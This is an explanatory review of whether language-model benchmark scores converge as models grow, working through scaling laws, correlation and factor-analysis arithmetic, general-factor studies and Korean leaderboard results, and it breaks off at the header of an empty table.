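# Do benchmark scores converge as language models grow?

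## What would it mean for benchmark scores to converge?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, on subjects such as school mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Researchers mostly agree that larger models usually score higher on most benchmarks, but they disagree about how the scores relate to one another as models grow. Some find that abilities converge, in that small models have scattered skills while in larger models strength in one area tends to go with strength in the rest. Others find that abilities diverge, because performance improves at different rates on different tasks, some abilities appear late, and the newest models specialise.

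Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard*, reported an early result of the first kind. They grouped the models on a public ranking of Korean-language systems by size. Among the smallest models, a high score on either of two tests tended to go with a low score on the other three. Among larger models, the relation was positive. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, sorted leading models by release date instead, and found weaker agreement between benchmarks among the newer ones. On four benchmarks, a single statistical dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but for only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, a group of just four models.

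These results do not necessarily conflict. They concern different models, and "converge" can refer to several different things.

### Model size, training compute and loss

A model's size, or parameter count, is the number of adjustable values inside it. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For standard models it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens.

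During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described their losses with this formula, known as a scaling law:

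L(N,D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

L0 is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated L0 = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.58, and a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.94. The (geometric) average probability assigned to the correct token is about 8% for the smaller model and about 14% for the larger one.

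These figures are only illustrations. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to replicate the fit and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants biased the predictions. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the law is also limited. It is accurate when model size and data are in balance, but off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. The paper corrected this by raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power, so that size and data interact. The law also describes only well-tuned models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traced it down to 4 million parameters, but only after a long search for good training settings. Trying 4 settings per model size showed no law, while trying 256 gave an accurate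 one.

### Why a smooth fall in loss does not fix a task score

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task depends on a small part of that text. Two models with the same loss can therefore be good at different tasks.

Loss and correctness are also different quantities. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss depends on the probability of the correct token and ignores whether a wrong token ranks above it. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong answer 45%, while another gives the right answer 30% and spreads the rest thinly over many wrong answers. The first model has the lower loss on this question, but if each model outputs its most probable answer, only the second answers correctly.

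*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed sharply (an emergent ability). Results for the same task could also differ between studies. On a common-sense test, scores went up and down as loss fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

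Some of this irregularity comes from the way researchers ask the questions. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when it was measured on the answer letter alone, and 61% when it was measured on the letter together with the full text of the answer.

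Citing earlier experiments, Lourie and colleagues say that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when they have equal loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. If so, all tasks that improve as loss falls must rank these models in the same order, whatever the shape of each task's curve. Public rankings mix models with very different training data, so the tasks need not agree on the order. The match between loss and capability may not be exact even for models trained on the same data. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) distinguishes "capacity-hungry" skills, which benefit from putting more of a fixed compute budget into parameters, from "data-hungry" skills, which benefit from more training text. To the extent that skills differ in this way, a model with more parameters and one trained on more text can reach a similar loss but have different strengths.

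### Three things "converge" can mean

**Scores can converge near a ceiling.** No model can score above 100%, so scores bunch together once most models approach that level. This bunching is weak evidence that the tests agree on which models are better. For example, three models could score 97, 96 and 95 on one test and 95, 96 and 97 on another. All six scores are within two points of each other, but the tests rank the models in opposite orders.

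**Tasks can rank models in the same order.** Most studies in the debate measure this by the correlation between tasks, which is how closely scores on two tasks rise and fall together across a group of models. This correlation can only be calculated for a group of models.

**One model's capability profile can become even.** A capability profile is the model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks. Users see an uneven profile when, for instance, a model writes good code but makes elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

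Strong correlation does not imply an even profile, as a small example makes clear:

| Model | Arithmetic | Reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Large | 30 | 90 | 60 |

Scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly, so anyone who knows a model's arithmetic score can work out its reading score exactly. But every model scores far higher on reading, and the gap triples as the models grow. A study that reported only the correlation would show complete agreement and leave out this growing gap.

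Evenness is also harder to define than correlation. Scoring 60% on an easy test and 60% on a hard one does not show equal ability, so researchers need a common yardstick. Held and colleagues divide the loss in one domain by the loss in a reference domain and ask whether this ratio moves towards 1 as training compute increases. Across the 255 models they trained, the answer depended on the domain. With one set of training data, the humanities questions in MMLU began 29% behind the science and mathematics questions and ended within 5%. The gap between American and Sri Lankan written English widened by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, even though the models improved on both. Held and colleagues conclude that scale is "not a universal equalizer". Their models were small by current standards, and they measured loss instead of test scores, but their ratio measures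 evenness directly, which a correlation cannot do.

### Measuring agreement between tests

Suppose five models take two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 65 |
| E | 70 | 75 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both tests have a mean of 50, so the models' distances from the mean are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 on Test 1, and −25, −5, −10, 15 and 25 on Test 2. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives 1,200. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for Test 1 and 1,600 for Test 2, so r is 1,200 divided by the square root of 1,000 × 1,600, or about 0.95.

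Rank (Spearman) correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Only B and C swap places between the two tests, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, prefers this measure for benchmarks because scores flatten out near the ceiling, which often makes the relation between two tests curved.

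Many tests make many pairs, so researchers use principal component analysis to get a single summary. They first rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures spread). The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. With two positively correlated tests, the weights are equal and the component's share of the total variance is (1 + r)/2, which is about 97% for the five models.

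The 97% share can mislead because it almost completely hides the fact that Model C scores ten points higher on Test 1 than on Test 2. Rescaling also removes any gap that all models have in common, so scores can correlate perfectly even when models have uneven profiles like those in the arithmetic and reading example.

For K tests that all correlate with each other at the same positive r, the first component's share is

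(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

The formula holds because each rescaled test contributes a variance of 1, for a total of K, while the component with equal weights has a variance of 1 from the tests themselves plus r for each of the other K − 1 tests. Krakauer's results can be used to check the formula on real data. The average correlations among the four benchmarks in the first three release periods were 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73. The formula gives 79%, about 92% and 80%, in line with the reported shares. In the latest period the average was 0.43, for which the formula gives 57%, while the reported share is 64%. The formula is exact only when all the correlations are equal. When they differ, the true share can be higher than the formula gives, but never lower.

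The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. With two unrelated tests the share is 50%, and with ten it is 10%. A share of 80% requires a correlation of 0.6 between two tests, or about 0.78 between every pair of ten. Comparing percentages from studies with different sets of benchmarks can therefore be misleading.

### The general factor

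In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain this. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. Papers on language models call it g, G or artificial general ability. Some use the first principal component as the factor, while others fit a model that separates shared variation from the error in each test.

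*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme cases. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability, so a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on another. In the other, every score is the model's level of general ability (g) multiplied by a number specific to the test item, plus error. Real benchmark data fall somewhere in between.

Finding a general factor does not reveal its cause. Krakauer distinguishes g, the general factor, as a statistical regularity from g as a mechanism that produces the scores. Kearns (2025) warns in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that for language models the factor may largely be a proxy for model size, which varies enormously between models and affects almost every task.

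### What each side predicts

| Models | If abilities draw together | If abilities come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak or negative correlations, since gains on one task do not carry over to others | No clear pattern, with many tasks near chance level (the score that guessing would earn) |
| Middle | Rising correlations and a growing first component | Temporary drops in correlation, as some abilities appear before others |
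| Large | High correlations on most tasks | A shrinking first component as developers specialise, with some tasks getting worse |

The usual explanation for the left-hand column is capacity. Park and colleagues suggest that a very small model lacks the capacity to learn skills that have little in common, while a larger model can learn them all. Park and Kim (2024), in *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study*, followed the same ranking for eleven months and described the smallest models as having "a fragmented skill set". *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) also reports stronger correlations between basic abilities in larger models, but it covers only eight models in three groups. The weak correlations among small models could also result from noisy scores that span a narrow range, even if the underlying abilities moved together.

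The columns differ most sharply for large models, but even there a strong general factor would not show whether a single ability underlies the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. To tell them apart, Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained for and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. However, outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

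## How closely do benchmarks agree, and how much of that is model size?

Researchers who pool models of many sizes nearly always find that models scoring higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. The strength of this agreement depends on which benchmarks and models they include, and part of it comes from comparing very large models with very small ones.

### Early studies

Most of this work uses factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between scores. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor explains 81% (0.9²) of the variance in the first test's scores and 64% (0.8²) in the second's.

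Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to 27 tasks and 29 models with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and no single factor dominated. The three factors were comprehension, such as summarising news articles (33% of the variance), next-word prediction (31%), and reasoning, such as school mathematics (17%). Larger models tended to do better on all three, and the logarithm of model size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension, 0.49 with next-word prediction and 0.51 with reasoning. But models tuned to follow instructions tended to be stronger at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and weaker at next-word prediction (−0.50), so size was not the only influence on how the abilities were related.

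The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected from such a small sample, but a second analysis with a different statistical method also produced three factors. The 29 models were also less varied than their number suggests, because 21 came from three companies (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21), often as several sizes or versions of one design.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than psychologists usually find in people, whose test scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, with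 a general factor accounting for 40% to 50% of the variance.

The choice of tests may explain some of this. Nine of the 12 came from subjects in one exam, MMLU, and the three composite tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured practically the same thing. Based on a theory of human intelligence, Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They also point out that longer tests give more precise scores, which allows higher correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

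The general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count, so a straight-line relation explains 29% (0.54²) of its variance. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.62, because the relation was curved. General ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly.

### Current figures

Newer benchmarks agree about as closely. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method count 15 benchmarks and swap the two category figures, which looks like a mistake.) Individual correlations are imprecise because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks.

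Kearns argues that if a mathematics benchmark agrees no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a test of history trivia, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability. In Epoch AI's figures, benchmarks in the same category agree slightly more than benchmarks in different categories (0.79 versus 0.68), but most of the agreement is not specific to a category.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks, covering areas such as graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and work in a computer terminal. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.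 If one factor accounts for all the correlations, these loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks, close to Epoch AI's median.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on a more varied set of 44 tasks, including legal questions, long documents, dialogue and ethical judgement, and settled on eight factors. That number depends partly on their method. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than random data would produce, while Maimon and colleagues kept enough to explain 85% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so any ability common to all tasks had to be included in one factor or spread over several. Finding eight skills therefore doesn't rule out a strong general factor in the same scores.

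Some tasks seem largely unrelated to the shared factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. Scores on the image version had almost no relation to the models' average scores on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09).

In another example, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string and recorded the length beyond which each model usually got the total wrong. The median was 50 items. This limit correlated only weakly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam (0.24) and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (0.31). Among the 103 models with public parameter counts, it correlated with size at 0.69. The comparison is rough because each correlation covers a different set of models,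 but it suggests that scores on a task can follow model size closely and still agree poorly with scores on other tasks.

### How much agreement would size alone produce?

Size can create a correlation between two tests that have nothing else in common. Suppose scores on one test correlate with size at a, and scores on the other at b. If size were the only link between the tests, they would correlate with each other at a × b. When the actual correlation is r, the partial correlation estimates what would remain among models of equal size:

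(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The figures from Ilić and Gignac allow a rough estimate of how much of the agreement is due to model size. If every test correlated with parameter count as strongly as the general factor did, at 0.54, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29, between any two tests. The actual average was 0.73, so the partial correlation controlling for size is (0.73 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.62. Using the rank correlation of 0.62 instead of 0.54 lowers the result to 0.56, so most of the agreement remains after controlling for size in both cases.

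This estimate assumes straight-line relations, but benchmark scores rarely follow them because they start near chance and flatten near the ceiling. A better correction has to allow for that shape.

### Removing size from 19 tasks

Kearns made such a correction with 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult language and logic problems such as detecting sarcasm, keeping track of objects that people swap, and recognising a shape from the code that draws it. Before the correction, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

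Kearns began by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the scores on each task:

predicted score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the parameter count and c is the chance level. A model whose log n equals β is halfway between chance and a perfect score, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. On a task with two options, for example, c is 50%, so such a model should score 75%. Size predicted scores on some tasks much better than on others. It explained 52% of the variance on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

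Kearns then subtracted each predicted score from the actual one. The difference, called a residual, is positive when a model does better than is normal for its size and negative when it does worse. The residuals still had an average correlation of 0.48 across tasks, so a model that beat expectations on one task tended to beat them on others, although a few pairs of tasks now had slightly negative correlations. If size were the only reason for the agreement, the average would be close to zero.

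Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation among the 19 tests by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48. With an average correlation of 0.64, the first principal component would explain about 66% of the variance, compared with about 51% at 0.48.

Differences in training and the tasks' shared format could explain the agreement that remains after accounting for model size, so it need not reflect a deep general ability. Parameter count is only one part of scale, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. A better-trained model will tend to score higher than its size predicts on many tasks at once. The 19 tasks are also all multiple-choice, so a model that handles that format badly may lose marks on all of them.

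### Does the general factor disappear?

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from a second analysis, which compares several factor models of the same scores. Some of them include model size as an influence on the factors and others leave it out. Some use the raw scores, while others first transform them to allow for the S-shaped curve. Leaving out constants, the transformed score is

log((score − c) / (1 − score))

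This enlarges score differences near chance level and near the ceiling. On a four-option test, a gain from 30% to 35% counts almost three times as much as a gain from 60% to 65%.

Each model had five factors. The table gives the largest ones, as shares of the variance that all five explain together.

| Factor model | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72% | 16% | not reported |
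| Transformed scores, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns compares the top row with the bottom row and concludes that the dominant factor was "illusory", a stand-in for model size. The middle row makes that conclusion hard to accept, because the dominant factor has already split in two there, although the model contains no information about size. The split must therefore come mainly from the transformation. Including size also doesn't remove its influence from the new factors. In the bottom row, size still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest. The models also allow factors to correlate, so a split into two does not show that the two are unrelated.

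Including size in the statistical model improved the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on two standard measures, which is a good reason to keep it. But the residuals give clearer evidence about the role of size, and they suggest that a substantial amount of the agreement between benchmarks doesn't depend on it.

The split factors may still be informative, because Kearns found that they rise at different model sizes. One rises early and covers simple counting and reading information from lists. Another rises later and covers logical deduction and sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers multi-step tasks, such as following a series of swaps. A single factor fitted to raw scores could hide this order, because all three abilities are low in the smallest models and high in the largest.

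### Separating general ability from each benchmark

*AI Cartography* takes a different approach to the same leaderboard. It covers more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks, and it uses answers to individual questions instead of total scores. The researchers compared six possible structures for the data and chose a bifactor model. In this model, success on each question depends on a general ability, g, which matters for every question, and on a specific ability, which matters only for questions from the same benchmark. For a question from benchmark k:

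log(p / (1 − p)) = a × g + d × s − b

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, s is the ability specific to benchmark k, and b is the question's difficulty. The values a and d measure how strongly p depends on each ability. The general ability g and the specific ability s are uncorrelated by definition, so s is whatever the questions in one benchmark have in common beyond g.

The bifactor model did well both at predicting answers that the researchers had held back and at reproducing the correlations between questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.95, while those of a model with only a general factor scored 0.90. A model with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95, but it was much worse at reproducing the correlations.

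The researchers then used latent regression to estimate how each ability changes with size. This method estimates the unobserved abilities and their relation to size together, whereas ordinary regression takes test scores as they are. Measurement error in a benchmark is therefore less likely to distort the estimated relation. The regression also accounted for the type of tuning and for differences between the people and organisations that submitted the models.

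| Ability | Change per tenfold increase in size | Stability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General factor (g) | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
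| Specific to IFEval (following exact instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Stability, which ranges from 0 to 1, equals β² / (β² + τ²), where β is the slope and τ is its standard deviation across repeated fits.

A tenfold increase in size raises g by 1.05. For a question with a = 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1.05, or about 2.9. If the question comes from MMLU-Pro and d is also 1, the specific ability adds another 0.52, and the odds are multiplied by about 4.8 in total.

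Size therefore acts mainly through the general factor, g, with an additional gain on academic knowledge. Larger models do score higher on BBH and GPQA, because g rises and every question depends on it. The near-zero slopes for these benchmarks mean that the part of performance specific to each one does not improve with size. *AI Cartography* interprets this as diminishing returns to size for complex reasoning, but the slopes are not enough to support that conclusion, since BBH and GPQA questions also help to define g.

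The paper's text reports a small but significant negative relation between model size and the MuSR-specific ability, while its table of slopes gives +0.04. A stability of 0.07 implies that the slope had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across fits, nearly four times the slope itself, so there is little support for either a rise or a decline in this ability as models grow. By the same calculation, the standard deviation for MMLU-Pro is about 0.45, so even the size of the extra gain on academic knowledge is very uncertain.

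Tuning separates the specific abilities much more than size does. Models with a chat template, which usually indicates training to follow instructions, were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval than models without one, but 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR and 0.66 lower on the one specific to GPQA. Two models of the same size could therefore have quite different capability profiles. These results do not prove that instruction training harms reasoning, because they are associations in leaderboard data and the labels for each model's tuning are often unreliable.

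*AI Cartography* gets its general factor from a bifactor model. Such models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and the researchers do not know whether they do so for language models. When the researchers shuffled questions at random between benchmarks, flexible factor models still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark labels correspond to real abilities.

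The numbers in *AI Cartography* are compatible with those of Kearns, who used the same leaderboard, although the two interpret the general factor differently. Kearns treats it as a stand-in for size, while *AI Cartography* treats it as a real and stable feature of the data. General ability can rise steeply with size and still differ between models of the same size. The correlation of 0.48 between Kearns's residuals is what we would expect if it did.

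Rankings can agree closely overall and still disagree about the best models. *AI Cartography* ranked models by g and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% were also in the top 10% by g, but only one was in the top 1% by g.

### Many entries share a base model

These studies contain less independent evidence than their large samples suggest, because many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a small number of base models. Some are fine-tuned versions, which have had a short period of extra training. Others are merges of existing models or compressed copies. Counting them all as separate models is a form of pseudo-replication.

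Treating related models as independent can make a correlation look much more precise than it is. The leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 distinct architectures (basic model designs) among its 4,576 entries. If the 4,395 models in the analysis were all independent, a correlation of 0.64 between two tasks would have a standard error of about 0.01. With 64 independent models, the standard error would be about 0.07. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since developers can train quite different base models with one architecture.

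Copies can also change the correlation itself. Suppose 50 people fine-tune a weak base model, 50 others fine-tune a strong one, and each changes the scores only slightly. Any two tests on which the strong base model does much better will correlate almost perfectly across the 100 models, even though the only real comparison is between the two base models. Fine-tuning for a single benchmark lowers the correlation, because it raises one score and leaves the rest unchanged.

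Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with this by removing copies in stages. They used clustering to find near-identical entries, and later removed models with similar names and the same parameter count. Their results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which is reassuring. However, two fine-tuned versions of one base model can have very different names, so the smallest sample may still contain many related models.

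*AI Cartography* keeps all the entries but estimates a separate average for each group of contributors. This helps when one contributor submits many similar models, but less when many contributors fine-tune the same base model, which is common on a public leaderboard.

### Why pooled correlations do not show a trend with size

A correlation across models of all sizes reflects score differences both between size groups and within them. Differences between groups can make the correlation strong on their own, so a strong correlation does not show that tasks become more correlated as models grow. In the example below, each cell gives a model's scores on two tests.

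| Size group | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Correlation within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 30, 30 | 0 |
| Middle | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 | 0 |
| Large | 70, 70 | 70, 80 | 80, 70 | 80, 80 | 0 |

Within each group, a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. The correlation across all 12 models is still 0.94, because the group averages are 25, 50 and 75 on both tests, and the differences between them are much larger than the variation within each group.

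Now suppose the tests agree perfectly among the large models, with two scoring 70 on both tests and two scoring 80 on both, while the other groups stay the same. The pooled correlation rises to 0.96. It also rises to 0.96 if the perfect agreement is among the small models instead. So the same pooled correlation could come from agreement that grows with model size or from agreement that shrinks.

Release dates can have the same effect. Epoch AI gives the example of time horizons, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure how long a task models can complete. METR's results cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. A low correlation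 for Fiction.liveBench might therefore reflect which models were tested rather than the skill it measures.

Kearns's correction removes the average difference between large and small models, but it still gives a single figure for the whole range. A correlation of 0.48 could combine weak agreement among small models with strong agreement among large ones, or the reverse. To find out, researchers have to calculate the correlations separately within size brackets, or ranges of parameter counts.

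## Do tasks become more correlated from small models to large ones?

Very few researchers have calculated correlations separately by model size, and their results disagree. On a Korean leaderboard, scores on two tests conflict with scores on the rest among the smallest models but agree with them among larger ones. In other data, correlations rise only slightly with model size, stay the same or fall, though the samples are usually too small to be conclusive.

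### The Korean leaderboard

Park and colleagues' Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard ranks models on five Korean tests. Four are translated from English, and the fifth, Ko-CommonGen v2, is new.

| Test | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ko-ARC | School science | 1,100 |
| Ko-HellaSwag | Common-sense continuations of a text | 10,000 |
| Ko-MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 14,000 |
| Ko-TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 800 |
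| Ko-CommonGen v2 | Everyday knowledge, by combining given concepts into a sensible sentence | 800 |

The questions are private. Park and colleagues found that less than 1% of them overlapped with any of three popular Korean training sets, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the scores.

Park and colleagues divided the models into three size brackets, under 3 billion parameters, 3 to 7 billion, and 7 to 14 billion. In the smallest bracket, Ko-TruthfulQA and Ko-CommonGen v2 correlated negatively with Ko-ARC, Ko-HellaSwag and Ko-MMLU. These correlations rose steadily with size and became positive. In the caption to their heatmaps, they more cautiously describe the values for small models as low or "sometimes negative", so some pairs may have stayed above zero. The reversal involves at most six of the ten pairs of tests, and they discuss it without giving the number of models in each bracket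 or a margin of error.

Park and Kim extended the analysis to 1,769 models and found the same pattern in the same size brackets. Some correlations were low or negative below 3 billion parameters, and most were higher between 7 and 14 billion. This is not an independent replication because, by their monthly counts, 1,034 of the 1,769 models (58%) were on the leaderboard by the end of January 2024, two weeks before the earlier paper's data ended.

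Park and Kim also compared the leaderboard's first five months with the full period, this time pooling all sizes. The correlation between Ko-TruthfulQA and Ko-HellaSwag rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while most others barely changed. They attribute the rise to the arrival of stronger models, particularly those with 7 billion parameters or more. But a pooled correlation can rise when the mix of models changes, even if it stays the same within every size bracket. The mix of training methods also changed, as models tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, went from 2% of monthly submissions to a peak of 29%.

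The leaderboard accepted no models above 30 billion parameters, and both analyses by size stop at 14 billion, so even their largest models are small by current standards.

### What could make a correlation negative?

Park and colleagues offer limited capacity only as "one interpretation" of the negative correlations. Neither paper tests this idea, and it explains low scores more easily than negative correlations. If small models couldn't do a task, they would all score near chance and the correlation would be close to zero. A negative correlation means that models that are better at one task tend to be worse at the other, so learning one skill would have to make a model worse at another.

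Random measurement error also pulls a correlation towards zero, not below it. The two unusual tests are short, which makes their scores less precise, but Ko-ARC is only slightly longer and still correlates strongly with Ko-HellaSwag and Ko-MMLU when models of all sizes are pooled.

Differences in size within a bracket could matter more. The smallest bracket could include models of 300 million and 2.7 billion parameters, a ninefold difference, while models in the top bracket differ at most twofold. In English data, Ilić and Gignac found that general ability rose most steeply below 10 billion parameters. A wide bracket should therefore produce stronger positive correlations between tests on which larger models do better, but the Korean result is the opposite. However, larger models have sometimes done worse on the English TruthfulQA. If the same is true of the Korean version, size alone could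 make it correlate negatively with the other tests. This would not explain the result for Ko-CommonGen v2.

Tuning is another possible cause. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models in *KoLA* on memorising facts, applying them and other uses of knowledge. Among models without instruction tuning, size had a rank correlation of 0.79 with memorisation and 0.02 with applying knowledge. Among tuned models, the figures were 0.34 and 0.53. Multiplying each pair gives a rough estimate of the correlation size alone would produce between the two abilities, about 0.02 for untuned models and 0.18 for tuned ones. Two brackets with different shares of tuned models could therefore show different correlations even if size had no effect on how abilities are related. Park and Kim list fine-tuning and training data among the influences they did not examine.

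### Three abilities measured with the same questions

*Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* describes a "Matthew effect", in which larger models have stronger correlations between three basic abilities. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. They measured language understanding by rephrasing the question and answer options and shuffling the options, problem solving by adding irrelevant context, and domain knowledge by adding another wrong option. GPT-4 Turbo then checked that the meaning had not changed.

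The three "abilities" are therefore scores on three versions of the same questions. A model that can answer the original question has a good chance of getting all three versions right, so the scores should be very highly correlated at any model size.

The researchers sorted eight models into three groups:

- **Small:** Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.
- **Middle:** Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B.
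- **Large:** Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, whose developers have not disclosed their sizes.

Calling the last group "large" is an assumption. On the original MMLU questions, Gemini Pro scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 68.1%, about the same as Yi 34B at 67.3%.

The paper does not state what the correlations in each group were calculated over. They can't come from the two small models on a single test, because any two points lie on a straight line and give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 (unless the scores are tied). For the middle and large groups together, the published rank correlations fit a calculation over 12 points, one for each of six models on each of two tests. Applying the same method to the published scores of each group gives these Pearson correlations, based on six points each:

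| Pair of abilities | Middle group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
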